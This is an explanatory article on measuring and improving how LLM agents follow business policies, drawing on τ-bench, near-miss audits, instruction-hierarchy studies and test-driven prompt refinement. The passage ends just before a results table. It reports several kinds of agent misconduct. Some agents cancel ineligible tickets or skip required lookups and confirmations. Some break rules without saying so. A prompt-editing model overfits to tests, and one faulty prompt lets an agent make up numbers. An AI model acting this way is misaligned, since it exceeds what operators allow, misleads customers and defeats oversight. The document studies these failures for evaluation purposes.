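# Keeping a language-model agent within policy: system prompts, gated workflows and policy documents

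## What does it mean for an agent to stay within policy, and how is that measured?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a message, replies or calls a piece of software, reads the response, and repeats this until the task is done. Companies have begun to let such agents book flights, change orders and pay refunds. An agent with those powers needs a policy, which is the organisation's written rules on what it may, must and must not do. The agent stays within policy when it takes no action the rules forbid and skips no step they require.

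Organisations use three methods to keep an agent within policy, often in combination. They can write the rules into the system prompt, the instructions that the operator puts before the conversation and that the model rereads at every turn, and refine the wording against tests. They can split the work into steps that the agent must complete in order. They can also supply the policy as a structured document, which the model reads or software turns into checks.

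### One cancellation, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an airline's agent that she booked an economy ticket this morning and wants to cancel it for a refund because her plans have changed. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rules for such a case from a widely used test. A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy or basic economy ticket qualifies only if the customer bought travel insurance. The agent must also get explicit confirmation before cancelling.

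A compliant agent first calls `get_reservation_details` with the booking number. This is a tool call, a structured request to run a function, and it only reads data. The airline's software returns the record, which shows when the customer bought the ticket, its fare class, and whether she took insurance. If the booking is less than 24 hours old, the agent tells her which reservation it is about to cancel and what she will get back, then asks her to confirm. If she says yes, the agent sends `cancel_reservation`, a state-changing call, which means it alters the airline's records. If the record instead shows an uninsured ticket bought three days ago, the agent should decline, whatever she said about when she bought it.

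The software might not enforce this order. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a cancellation tool that checks only that the reservation exists and then marks it cancelled. The tool does not check timing, fare class or insurance, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error message. A stricter tool would reject the call, and the agent could then correct itself. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) deliberately mixed the two designs in *τ-bench*, the test that supplied the airline rules. Its tools reject a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but the agent must work out from the policy how many bags the customer has to pay for.

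### Forbidden actions and omitted steps

The agent can go wrong by cancelling a ticket that does not qualify, which is a forbidden action. It can also go wrong by cancelling a ticket that does qualify without opening the record first, or without waiting for confirmation. The customer then gets what she was entitled to, but the agent has skipped a step and acted without good grounds.

Omitted steps are a large part of the problem because policies consist largely of steps. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) classed 67.4% of the requirements in an airline's customer-service policy as procedural, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility or obtaining consent. Nearly all the requirements in a shop's and a phone company's policies were also procedural. The share that prescribes a sequence is much smaller, at 54.0% for the phone company and under 5% for the other two. Software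 can often check an unordered prerequisite when the agent proposes an action such as a cancellation. A prescribed sequence also governs what the agent says and looks up earlier, when there may be no state-changing call to check.

Breaches also differ in their cause. In *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), the agent typically skips something the policy requires, though neither it nor the customer means any harm. Much of the research on safeguards for language models instead concerns hostile users and harmful content. The other cause of breaches is pressure from the user, who may insist, plead, or lie about when they booked.

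A skipped lookup involves both causes. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who asks a clinic's agent for an appointment and, for convenience, includes a customer number and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly every agent accepted this claim and calculated the payment without opening the customer record. This does no harm if the patient is telling the truth, but a patient who lies also gets the discount.

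### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Most measurements of policy-following come from τ-bench, which the customer-service AI company Sierra published in June 2024, and from its successors. Yao and colleagues built two simulated businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy that goes in the agent's system prompt. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent about who the customer is and what she wants. It cannot see the agent's tool calls. The researchers wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one correct final state of the database.

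That design makes scoring simple. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, such as a total. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers must do some of the work themselves. For example, the agent cannot turn off airplane mode on a customer's phone, so it has to ask the customer to do it and find out whether that helped. The researchers combined small faults into 2,285 possible tasks and sampled 114. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of shop tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of phone tasks. Its score on the phone tasks rose by 18 points when the researchers also gave it control of the customer's phone, so part of its difficulty was in guiding the customer rather than in applying the policy.

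A failed task is therefore weak evidence that the agent broke a rule. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures on the shop tasks and attributed only a quarter of them to misunderstanding the rules or the domain. In over half, the agent filled in a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information. The simulated customer can also cause a failure. Barres and colleagues had annotators read sample conversations, and the customer's errors made success impossible in 13% of those with the airline, 12% with the shop and 6% with the phone company.

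The agent should decline the request in a refusal task, as with the uninsured ticket from three days ago, and carry it out with every required step in a permitted task. *POLICYGUIDE* counts 24 refusal tasks and 26 permitted ones for the airline, 43 and 71 for the phone company, and only 7 and 107 for the shop.

Reporting the groups separately is useful because an agent can pass a refusal task by doing nothing. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, tests those models on the airline tasks. Its *τ²-Bench* page gives an example much like the one above, in which a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy booking that is more than 24 hours old. The scoring program checks only that the database has not changed, so an agent that refused to help every customer would pass. If all 24 airline refusal tasks work this way, such an agent would score 48%.

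### Repeated trials and pass^k

OpenRouter ran that cancellation more than once with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In one run the agent read the record, which showed that the ticket did not qualify, but cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another it cited the 24-hour rule and refused. A language model's output is partly random, so one success is weak evidence that the agent will follow the policy with the next customer.

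Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the estimated chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent has made n attempts and c of them succeeded, then

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure.

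Say the agent handles the cancellation correctly in three trials out of four.

- pass^1 = C(3,1) / C(4,1) = 3/4 = 0.75, the ordinary success rate.
- pass^2 = C(3,2) / C(4,2) = 3/6 = 0.5. Four attempts make six pairs, and three of those pairs avoid the failure.
- pass^4 = C(3,4) / C(4,4) = 0/1 = 0, since nobody can pick four successes out of three.

Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. For k = 2, this agent would score a perfect 1. That measure suits code, where tests can pick out the good attempt, but not airline service, where the customer gets only one attempt.

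pass^k also separates agents that look alike on average. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^4 of 0.75. One that succeeds three times out of four on every task has the same pass^1 and a pass^4 of 0. Real agents fall somewhere between. GPT-4o's success rate in the shop was 61%, and its pass^8 was below 25%. Had every task been equally hard for it, with each attempt independent, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so there must have been a core of tasks that it got right nearly every time.

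With four trials, a single task's pass^4 score can only be 0 or 1, so it is a rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 0.75 on a task would pass all four trials about 32% of the time. Averaging over tasks reduces the noise, but the airline domain has only 50 tasks, so each one can move pass^4 by two percentage points.

In *POLICYGUARD*, GPT 5.4 with the airline policy in its system prompt and no other safeguard had a pass^4 of 0.46 overall, but 0.75 on refusal tasks and 0.19 on permitted ones. It was much less reliable at completing legitimate requests than at refusing improper ones, and its overall score was no better than that of the hypothetical agent that refuses everybody.

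### Outcome scores and process scores

All the figures so far are outcome scores, which measure whether the conversation ended with the right result. A process score measures whether the agent took the required steps along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an agent could break the policy by returning a customer's goods without first asking for confirmation and still receive a full outcome score.

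In the cancellation case, an agent that believes what the customer says about this morning can cancel at once without checking the record. If she told the truth, the final database is correct. Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM call it a near-miss when an agent bypasses a required check and reaches the correct result by luck.

The method finds near-misses using guards, pieces of code that test a proposed tool call against the policy. Software generated these guards from the airline's rules. For each state-changing call in a finished conversation, the method reruns the guard and notes which records the guard needs to consult. It then searches the earlier part of the conversation for that lookup or another that would have returned the same information. If there is none, the agent made the call without the information needed to check it against the policy.

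The researchers ran six models on a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks. Each model attempted every task four times, giving 200 conversations per model. Near-misses can occur only when the agent changes something, so the researchers also calculated the near-miss rate over just the conversations where it did.

| Model | Conversations with a state-changing call | Near-misses, share of all 200 | Near-misses, share of those with a state-changing call |
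|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 6.1% | 8.4% |

The ranking deserves little weight because each percentage is based on only 8 to 17 conversations. Qwen also often changed records when it should not have, which increased the denominator and partly explains its low rate. The general level is more informative, though if anything it makes the agents look better than they are. The last column divides by every conversation with a state-changing call, including those that ended wrongly, so the share among apparent successes must be higher. The study also left out rules about confirmation. It would catch an agent that accepted the user's "this morning" without checking the record, but not one that checked the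 record and then made the change without asking the user to confirm.

Agents most often skipped the check that a new flight was still available before moving a customer onto it. The researchers had added a tool for looking up flight status, though they also accepted an ordinary flight search as evidence of the check. Agents less often cancelled without the required lookup. In several other cases the agent charged or refunded the payment method on the original booking without checking that it was still valid.

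Scoring an agent's process requires someone to decide what counts as having checked. One of the researchers labelled about 400 conversations by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced those labels exactly, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex raised so many false alarms that only 35% to 41% of its reports were correct. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes a broader approach using AgentPex, a Microsoft tool that uses AI to extract rules from an agent's prompts and then judge the record of its actions against them. This can cover rules that a database lookup would miss, but it relies on a model to interpret them correctly.

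### Where current models stand

The leading models score almost the same on the airline tasks. In OpenRouter's table, last updated from runs on 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 leads with 80.0%, followed by Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7%. Since models of such different ages score within two points of each other, the test probably no longer distinguishes between them. Mistakes by the simulated customers may explain some of the remaining failures. Princeton's *Benchmark* page also lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set.

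In March 2026 Sierra released a harder successor, *τ³-Bench*, which adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents that the agent has to search on its own. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when the researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed. By May GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, according to ZenML, a company that makes tools for running AI systems. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3.

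Scores are harder to find for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models of December 2026. One reason may be that in September Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, replaced the banking test in its main index with office-automation tasks (announcement archived by The Code).

Most published experiments on keeping agents within policy used older models, from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2026. Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. *POLICYGUIDE* reports 64% for GPT 5.4 on single attempts at the airline tasks, while OpenRouter reports 80% for the earlier GPT-5.1, but the two used different models to play the customer and different grading rules. Comparisons between methods are most informative when one study ran both on the same model.

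## How well does a model follow a policy written into its system prompt?

The simplest way to give an agent a policy is to paste the text into its system prompt, as τ-bench does. This needs no extra software, but an organisation can rely on it only as far as the model follows the policy.

### What a system prompt does

A language model takes in a single sequence of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The system prompt is the first part of that sequence. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical template, which places the standing instructions between an opening and a closing marker. Similar markers set off the user's message and the start of the model's reply. In an agent, tool responses go into the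 same sequence.

A rule in the system prompt changes how likely the model is to write each possible response. Suppose the airline customer with the uninsured, three-day-old ticket asks for a refund. Without the policy in its prompt, the model would probably write a `cancel_reservation` call, since that is what she wants. The rule about insurance makes a refusal much more likely. But nothing in the process checks the finished call against the rule, and there is still some chance that the model writes the forbidden call.

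*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes tests in which the system prompt and the user gave eight models incompatible instructions about formatting, wording or style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some went against it, and for others it made no difference which of the two carried an instruction. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, usually followed the user, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised the share of replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though they tried this on only one model and four conflicts.

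### Which instruction wins a conflict

Developers train models to rank their sources of instructions. In the usual order, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns. The airline's policy should then override a customer's plea for an exception, and the model should ignore any instruction hidden in a web page.

The best current models put the system prompt above the user, and the user above text from tools, most of the time. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of tests, and the user's task over text from a tool in 69.6%. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 98% and 97% on these two measures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% and 100%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B scored 60% and 5%.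 Some models did well on the first measure but much worse on the second, such as Grok 4.20, which scored 93% and 61%.

Compliance also varied by kind of rule, which the averages don't show. Models followed limits on topic and attitude, such as a ban on disparaging a brand, in 94% of the tests against users. They followed limits on which tools they could call in only 71%, and a ban on all tools in 53%. This weakness is a problem for an agent whose tools move money. Each test also contained just one user message, so the figures don't measure whether models keep following a rule when a customer argues over many messages.

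Such a test makes it hard to tell why models follow the system prompt over a user's message, because the two differ in several ways at once. The system prompt comes first, sits between different markers, and reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models, varying these features separately while keeping the wording fixed. In one trial, the operator's policy required one capitalization style for field names, while the user's message, a tool response and a saved note each called for a different one. Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool response.

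The order of two conflicting lines strongly affected which one was followed, and the effect depended on whether they shared a message. Among replies that followed either line, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. The first line also had the advantage when both were in the system message, where replies followed the second at most 36% of the time. An operator who corrects a policy by adding a line at the bottom, without deleting the old rule, may therefore see little change.

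The system markers gave less protection than the official ranking implies. In every Qwen model, later lines overrode a policy at the start of the system message in most conflicts. The policy prevailed in most conflicts in gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models trained on the ranking, at least when those models acted at all. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the same policy text did better as a labelled message from the user than as a real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 14 models. Laddha and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models, and GPT 5.4's scores suggest that training can establish the ranking much more firmly, so an operator should test the particular model it plans to use.

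The models also seldom mentioned a conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict flagged the conflict or hedged.

### What happens as rules accumulate

Even when a policy doesn't conflict with what the user wants, the model has many rules to follow. A 2025 test called IFScale asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, each required by a separate instruction. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) rescored 5,993 of those reports from 24 model configurations. With 10 instructions, every configuration followed 92% to 100% of them. With 500, the share followed ranged from 7% for Llama 4 Scout to 69% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

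Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones still miss rules, and with far fewer rules in the prompt if the standard is following every one. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present, such as an exact number of paragraphs and a set closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Each entry in the table is the share of 160 essays that broke no rule.

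| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Models can follow even fewer rules at once when the rules are harder. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, combined up to 12 rules such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet or making every sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, satisfied all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that point at six rules, and 12 of the models at three or fewer. Few customer-service policies contain rules this contorted, so the steep decline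 as rules are added is more useful than the exact thresholds, which are a poor guide to how many refund rules a model can follow.

An airline's policy also differs from a list of required words because most of it is irrelevant to any one customer. Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to this situation. They took items from real instruction files for coding agents and turned most of them into checkable writing instructions, many of which applied only to one kind of text, such as an email. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 between 5 and 3,200 of these items at a time. The number of relevant instructions Sonnet followed peaked at about 24, when the file held 200 items. With all 3,200, it followed about four, even though the larger file contained everything in the smaller one.

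Sonnet followed 91% of the relevant instructions in a 40-item file, but only 5% of those same instructions in the full file, which is close to chance. The starting rate depended heavily on the items, and was 47% for another 40-item file. A policy with a few dozen rules is far shorter than one with 3,200, but the result does show that adding rules that don't apply can make a model follow fewer of the ones that do.

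### Whether rules fail independently

A small failure rate on each rule can add up to a large one overall. If a model keeps each of 20 rules 98% of the time, and a failure on one has no bearing on the others, it keeps all 20 with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The model would break at least one of its 20 rules in one of every three conversations. To follow all 20 in 95% of conversations, it would need to follow each one about 99.7% of the time.

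This calculation assumes that the success rate for each rule stays fixed as the list grows, but the rate falls. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an essay that followed all of them 93.8% of the time, which corresponds to 99.4% per rule if failures are independent. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in the longer list 77% of the time. It did so 24% of the time, which corresponds to 96.5% per rule. The extra rules only required or banned a word, so harder rules cannot explain the drop.

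Following one rule can also make it impossible to follow others. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions at once, including one to output valid JSON, a strict data format. The model produced the JSON and broke four other rules as a result. JSON has no place for a closing "Summary:" line or an "Assumptions" heading, the whole reply counted as an overlong title, and it contained a capital letter where lower case was required. The model met the word limit and two other rules, and its reply gave no sign that anything was wrong.

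To see how common this was, the researchers tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Some of the possible pairs still failed together more often than their separate rates predicted. When asked for exactly five bullet points and an "Assumptions" section, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never produced both. The researchers estimated that about 12% of pairs clashed this way, but their 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes that figure. It is safer to say that a minority of pairs clashed.

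Anand and Chattaraj combined instructions at random and did not remove combinations that were impossible to satisfy. The share of instructions followed was about 96% with one instruction. With 20, it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. A set of 20 leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, so it nearly always contains several contradictions, and no model could have scored 100%. These contradictions therefore account for part of the drop.

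Vasileva filtered out incompatible rules before testing, and most of the interference disappeared. Across 601 pairs of rules, the average correlation between failures was 0.067, where 0 means no link and 1 means that the two rules always fail together. The remaining link came mainly from rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong sentence count breaks every rule that refers to it. Removing contradictions from a policy should therefore make it more accurate to estimate how often a model follows every rule by multiplying the compliance rates for each one. But if the model follows each rule 98% of the time, it will still often break at least one rule in a long list.

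Some pairs of instructions may be hard to satisfy together even when they don't directly conflict. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, argue that these "soft conflicts" help explain why compliance falls as instructions are added. Their conflict score for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten. However, the score adds up over pairs, and each instruction is paired with one other in a set of two and nine others in a set of ten, so the score per pairing stays at about 0.23. The model followed each instruction 88% of the time, and at that rate at least one of two independent instructions would fail about 23% of the time. The score may therefore reflect ordinary failures more than tension between instructions.

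In longer tasks, failures cluster, so agents complete more tasks without a breach than they would if failures were independent. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked coding agents against an average of 33 requirements per task. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 86% of the checks and passed every check in 28% of tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed every check in under 1% of tasks. The other seven models passed 80% to 84% of checks and completed 10% to 18% of tasks without a breach. Language models judged these results, and such judges can be too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a model judged that 66% of responses met all ten instructions, while a program found that 21% did.

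An organisation therefore cannot use the success rates of individual rules to calculate how often its agent will follow the whole policy. It has to count the conversations in which the agent followed every applicable rule.

### What format, placement and wording change

Operators often try to improve compliance by changing how the rules are formatted. Eliav wrote the same rules as a markdown list (with headings and bullets), plain text, prose and a table, and placed them either in the system prompt or in the user's message. No format was reliably best. The share of rules kept usually differed by no more than about two percentage points between markdown and plain text. Qwen 35B showed the clearest difference, doing better with plain text by up to 4.8 points, at 160 rules. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a large gap, scoring 18 points lower with prose than with plain text at 40 rules. Many of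 the bad replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules.

Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message made a larger difference for most models, but it helped some and hurt others. With 160 rules, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 for Gemini. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. An organisation would have to test its own model to find out which placement works better, and might have to test again after each upgrade.

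Firmer wording raised compliance, at least when a user challenged a rule directly. When McCauley and colleagues stated each rule plainly, models followed it in 78% of tests. Compliance rose to 93% when they added clauses that ruled out workarounds and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. Weaker models gained most. Qwen 3 235B went from 33% to 71%, while GPT 5.4 started at 98% and had little room to improve.

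When the researchers also prescribed the exact refusal, average compliance dropped back to 85%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 89% to 41%. The models may have kept the original rule as often as before, because a pass now also required them to give the scripted refusal. A policy writer who scripts a refusal therefore adds another instruction that the model can fail to follow.

Having a model rewrite the instructions can also help. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group instructions by type, merge those that overlapped, and note which should take priority in a conflict. Across sets of 8 to 20 instructions, the new version raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but didn't improve Sonnet's own. Reordering the list or padding it with extra words barely helped GPT-5-mini, so the benefit came from the rewriting. Even so, with 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini's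 follow rate rose only from 20% to 32%.

Vasileva found that planning beforehand made no difference, while self-correction or taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more rules. Self-correction and repeated attempts suit unsent text, because an agent that notices its mistake after a refund has gone through cannot revise it.

### Instruction files and long sessions

Coding agents also work through long tasks under standing instructions. Developers put project rules in a file, often named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent loads at the start of every session. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,867 code repositories in which these files more than doubled in length over their lifetimes, while deletions became rarer.

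McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether a configuration file's length and layout, within the usual range, affect how well an agent follows it. He ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The file contained one rule that a program could easily check: every new or modified function had to begin with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule.

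None of these changes had a detectable effect. Compliance was 60% with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line file. It was 68% with the rule at the top and 62% with the rule at the bottom, a gap that chance could explain. The contradictory instruction changed compliance by less than half a point. McMillan scored one rule amid ordinary project notes, so these results do not refute the experiments with hundreds of competing rules, and his test could have missed differences of a few points. The results do suggest that trimming a 500-line file will not by itself make a model reliable, because the agent failed to follow even a very simple rule in roughly a third of functions.

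The agent's task mattered more. It added the comment to 71% of functions when building an analytics page but to only 45% when reworking an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying) also fell by 5.6% with each further function. An agent that started at 80% compliance would be at about 69% ten functions later.

That average combines very different results from different tasks. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function on the analytics page, but showed no steady decline when the agent added a login system. Much of the drop on the analytics page came from interface components, where compliance went from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, while page and layout files stayed high. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data rather than setting out to test it, so it needs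 replication.

Models' accuracy in following instructions declines similarly over long conversations. Kutomanov's review of earlier research describes SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn dialogues, in which accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single standing instruction and by more than 38% with several. The system prompt is still present at every turn, but it makes up a shrinking share of what the model reads and competes with more and more newer text.

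Repeating the rules near the end of the input can help. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov also describes, users introduced up to six requirements during a 20-turn dialogue about images. Restating them all at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22 points on average. Those requirements were scattered through the dialogue, so the gain may be smaller for a policy that is already in one place. For an airline agent, the natural time for a reminder is just before a state-changing call.

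### What a prompt can and cannot give

Prompting is attractive mainly because it achieves a lot with little work. In McMillan's main test project, none of 524 functions had the tracking comment without an instruction file, and about two thirds did once the file asked for it. An operator can change a rule by editing a sentence. However, the model processes the whole prompt again at every step. Liu and colleagues cite research in which instruction files raised running costs by a fifth or more without a matching gain in completed tasks.

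A model can also apply a written policy to cases that its authors never listed. If the policy explains why the airline grants refunds, the model can apply that reason to a customer whose flight left on time but from a different airport. Prompting suits rules about tone or subject matter for the same reason. A program would struggle to recognise every disparaging remark about a competitor, but models were good at avoiding such remarks even when users asked for them.

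Prompting cannot guarantee that a model will follow a policy. If an agent follows the refund rule 99% of the time and receives 10,000 improper requests, it will approve about 100 of them. Better wording may reduce that number, and testing can estimate it, but the model still receives the airline's rule and the customer's argument as text in the same sequence. When the model breaks the rule, it usually gives no sign that it has done so. An airline that cannot accept those 100 refunds needs something outside the model to check each cancellation before it goes through.

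## Can a test suite make a system prompt reliable?

Software engineers write tests, fix what fails, and keep the tests to catch any later change that undoes the fix. An operator can refine a system prompt in the same way. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) described a method that automates most of this work and tried it on four simulated business agents. Few teams seem to test this thoroughly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that agent projects mostly contain conventional regression tests, and that tests of whether an agent oversteps its permissions are much less systematic.

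### From a policy to tests

Rehan's method starts with a specification, a structured file that lists the agent's tools and any order in which it must call them. The file also ranks the policies, for example by putting the protection of personal data above helpfulness. A decision tree sets out the conditions the agent must check and what it must do at the end of each branch. For the airline, the tree would branch on who cancelled the flight, the age of the booking, the fare class and the insurance. The engineer can add examples to show what vague words such as "destructive" mean.

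A language model in a role called TestSmith turns this file into tests. It may test a behaviour only if it can cite the clause that requires it. It writes a basic test for each end point of the tree, reworded versions that should give the same result, and pairs of cases where changing one condition should change the result. Three tests for the cancellation case might look like this:

| Test | Booking record | Scripted customer | The agent passes if |
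|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Economy, uninsured, three days old | Asks for a refund and says she booked this morning | It calls `get_reservation_details` and never calls `cancel_reservation` |
| Reworded claim | The same | Says she only bought the ticket a few hours ago and wants her money back | It does the same as in the false-claim test |
| Recent booking | The same, but three hours old | Sends the false-claim message, then says yes if the agent asks her to confirm | It reads the record, asks for confirmation, and cancels only after she says yes |

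A program can score most of this from the list of tool calls. To make the rest checkable too, Rehan's agents end each turn by calling a `respond` tool, whose fields record the decision and the branch of the tree that led to it. The mock records also contain fake personal details, such as a social security number, and an agent that repeats one fails the test.

Scripted customer messages avoid the errors that simulated customers introduce in τ-bench. But a scripted customer cannot react to what the agent says, so these tests are a poor guide to how the agent would handle a long argument.

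### Editing the prompt until it passes

A second model role, PromptSmith, edits the prompt. It runs the tests, groups the failures by cause, and makes the smallest edit that should fix the largest group. Then it runs the tests again. Once fewer than ten tests fail, it works on those alone for up to eight attempts before returning to the full suite. Rehan allowed six rounds and called a run "compiled" if the agent passed the whole suite within them.

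PromptSmith can also rewrite the tool descriptions, which the model reads alongside the system prompt. In one of Rehan's examples, the original description is "Verify user identity." The rewritten version lists the details needed and requires the agent to call the tool before any change to an account and to refuse if verification fails. An airline could likewise put the confirmation rule in the description of `cancel_reservation`.

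PromptSmith may fit the prompt to the tests rather than to the policy. Suppose it has only the false-claim test and adds the line "Refuse customers who say they have just booked." The agent now passes that test, and probably the reworded version too, but it will turn away every honest customer who booked this morning. The recent-booking test would expose the mistake.

PromptSmith therefore has access to only 40% to 70% of the tests. The rest stay hidden in separate storage, and the agent takes them after editing ends. The hidden tests are mostly reworded messages, borderline values and paired cases, since the basic test for each branch is visible. In production, Rehan would add any hidden test that the agent fails to the visible set and compile again. The operator would then need new hidden tests, because the old ones no longer measure how the agent handles unfamiliar cases.

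### Testing the tests

A suite can also pass a bad prompt because it has no test for the prompt's fault. Programmers look for such gaps with mutation testing, in which they break a program on purpose and check whether any test fails. Rehan applies this to prompts. A third model role, MutationSmith, receives the finished prompt and a list of plausible mistakes, such as skipping confirmation before a cancellation. It writes a faulty prompt for each mistake, and a separate check confirms the agent's behaviour has changed. The visible tests then run against each faulty prompt.

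If the airline's suite contained only the false-claim and reworded-claim tests, a prompt that let the agent cancel without confirmation would pass both, because the agent should refuse those requests anyway. To catch the fault, the engineer would need to add a test in which the agent should cancel.

In Rehan's experiments, 87% of the intended mistakes changed the agent's behaviour. The first-version test suites caught 96% of those on average, and the revised suites caught them all. One mistake that the first-version suites missed let an on-call assistant skip looking up its runbook, the written procedure for handling an incident. It went undetected in both of the runs that compiled for that agent. Another let a data-analysis agent make up numbers, and went undetected in one run of three. The scores leave out the 13% of mistakes that MutationSmith could not bring about, some of which may reflect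 real gaps in the tests.

Ordinary test suites miss many permission faults. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults, one at a time, in ten systems where several agents share the work. In an airline example, one agent answers general questions and is not allowed to change seats. If someone deletes that restriction, the system can still answer most requests, so tests of task success still pass. On faults involving forbidden tool calls, the best of three ordinary suites had a detection score of 0.56 out of 1. A suite with a test for every tool, handoff and restriction scored 1. That suite was designed as an upper bound, but its result suggests that each prohibition should have at least one test that tries to get the agent to break it.

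### Results, and what happens when the policy changes

Rehan tested agents for customer support, data analysis, incident response and expense approval. Each had a first specification and a revised one with two or three changes, such as a new tool or a stricter rule. To revise the prompt, PromptSmith started from the finished first prompt and had access only to tests of the new specification. Rehan then ran the agent on the first version's tests for behaviour that should not have changed. The last column of the table gives the share of these tests it passed.

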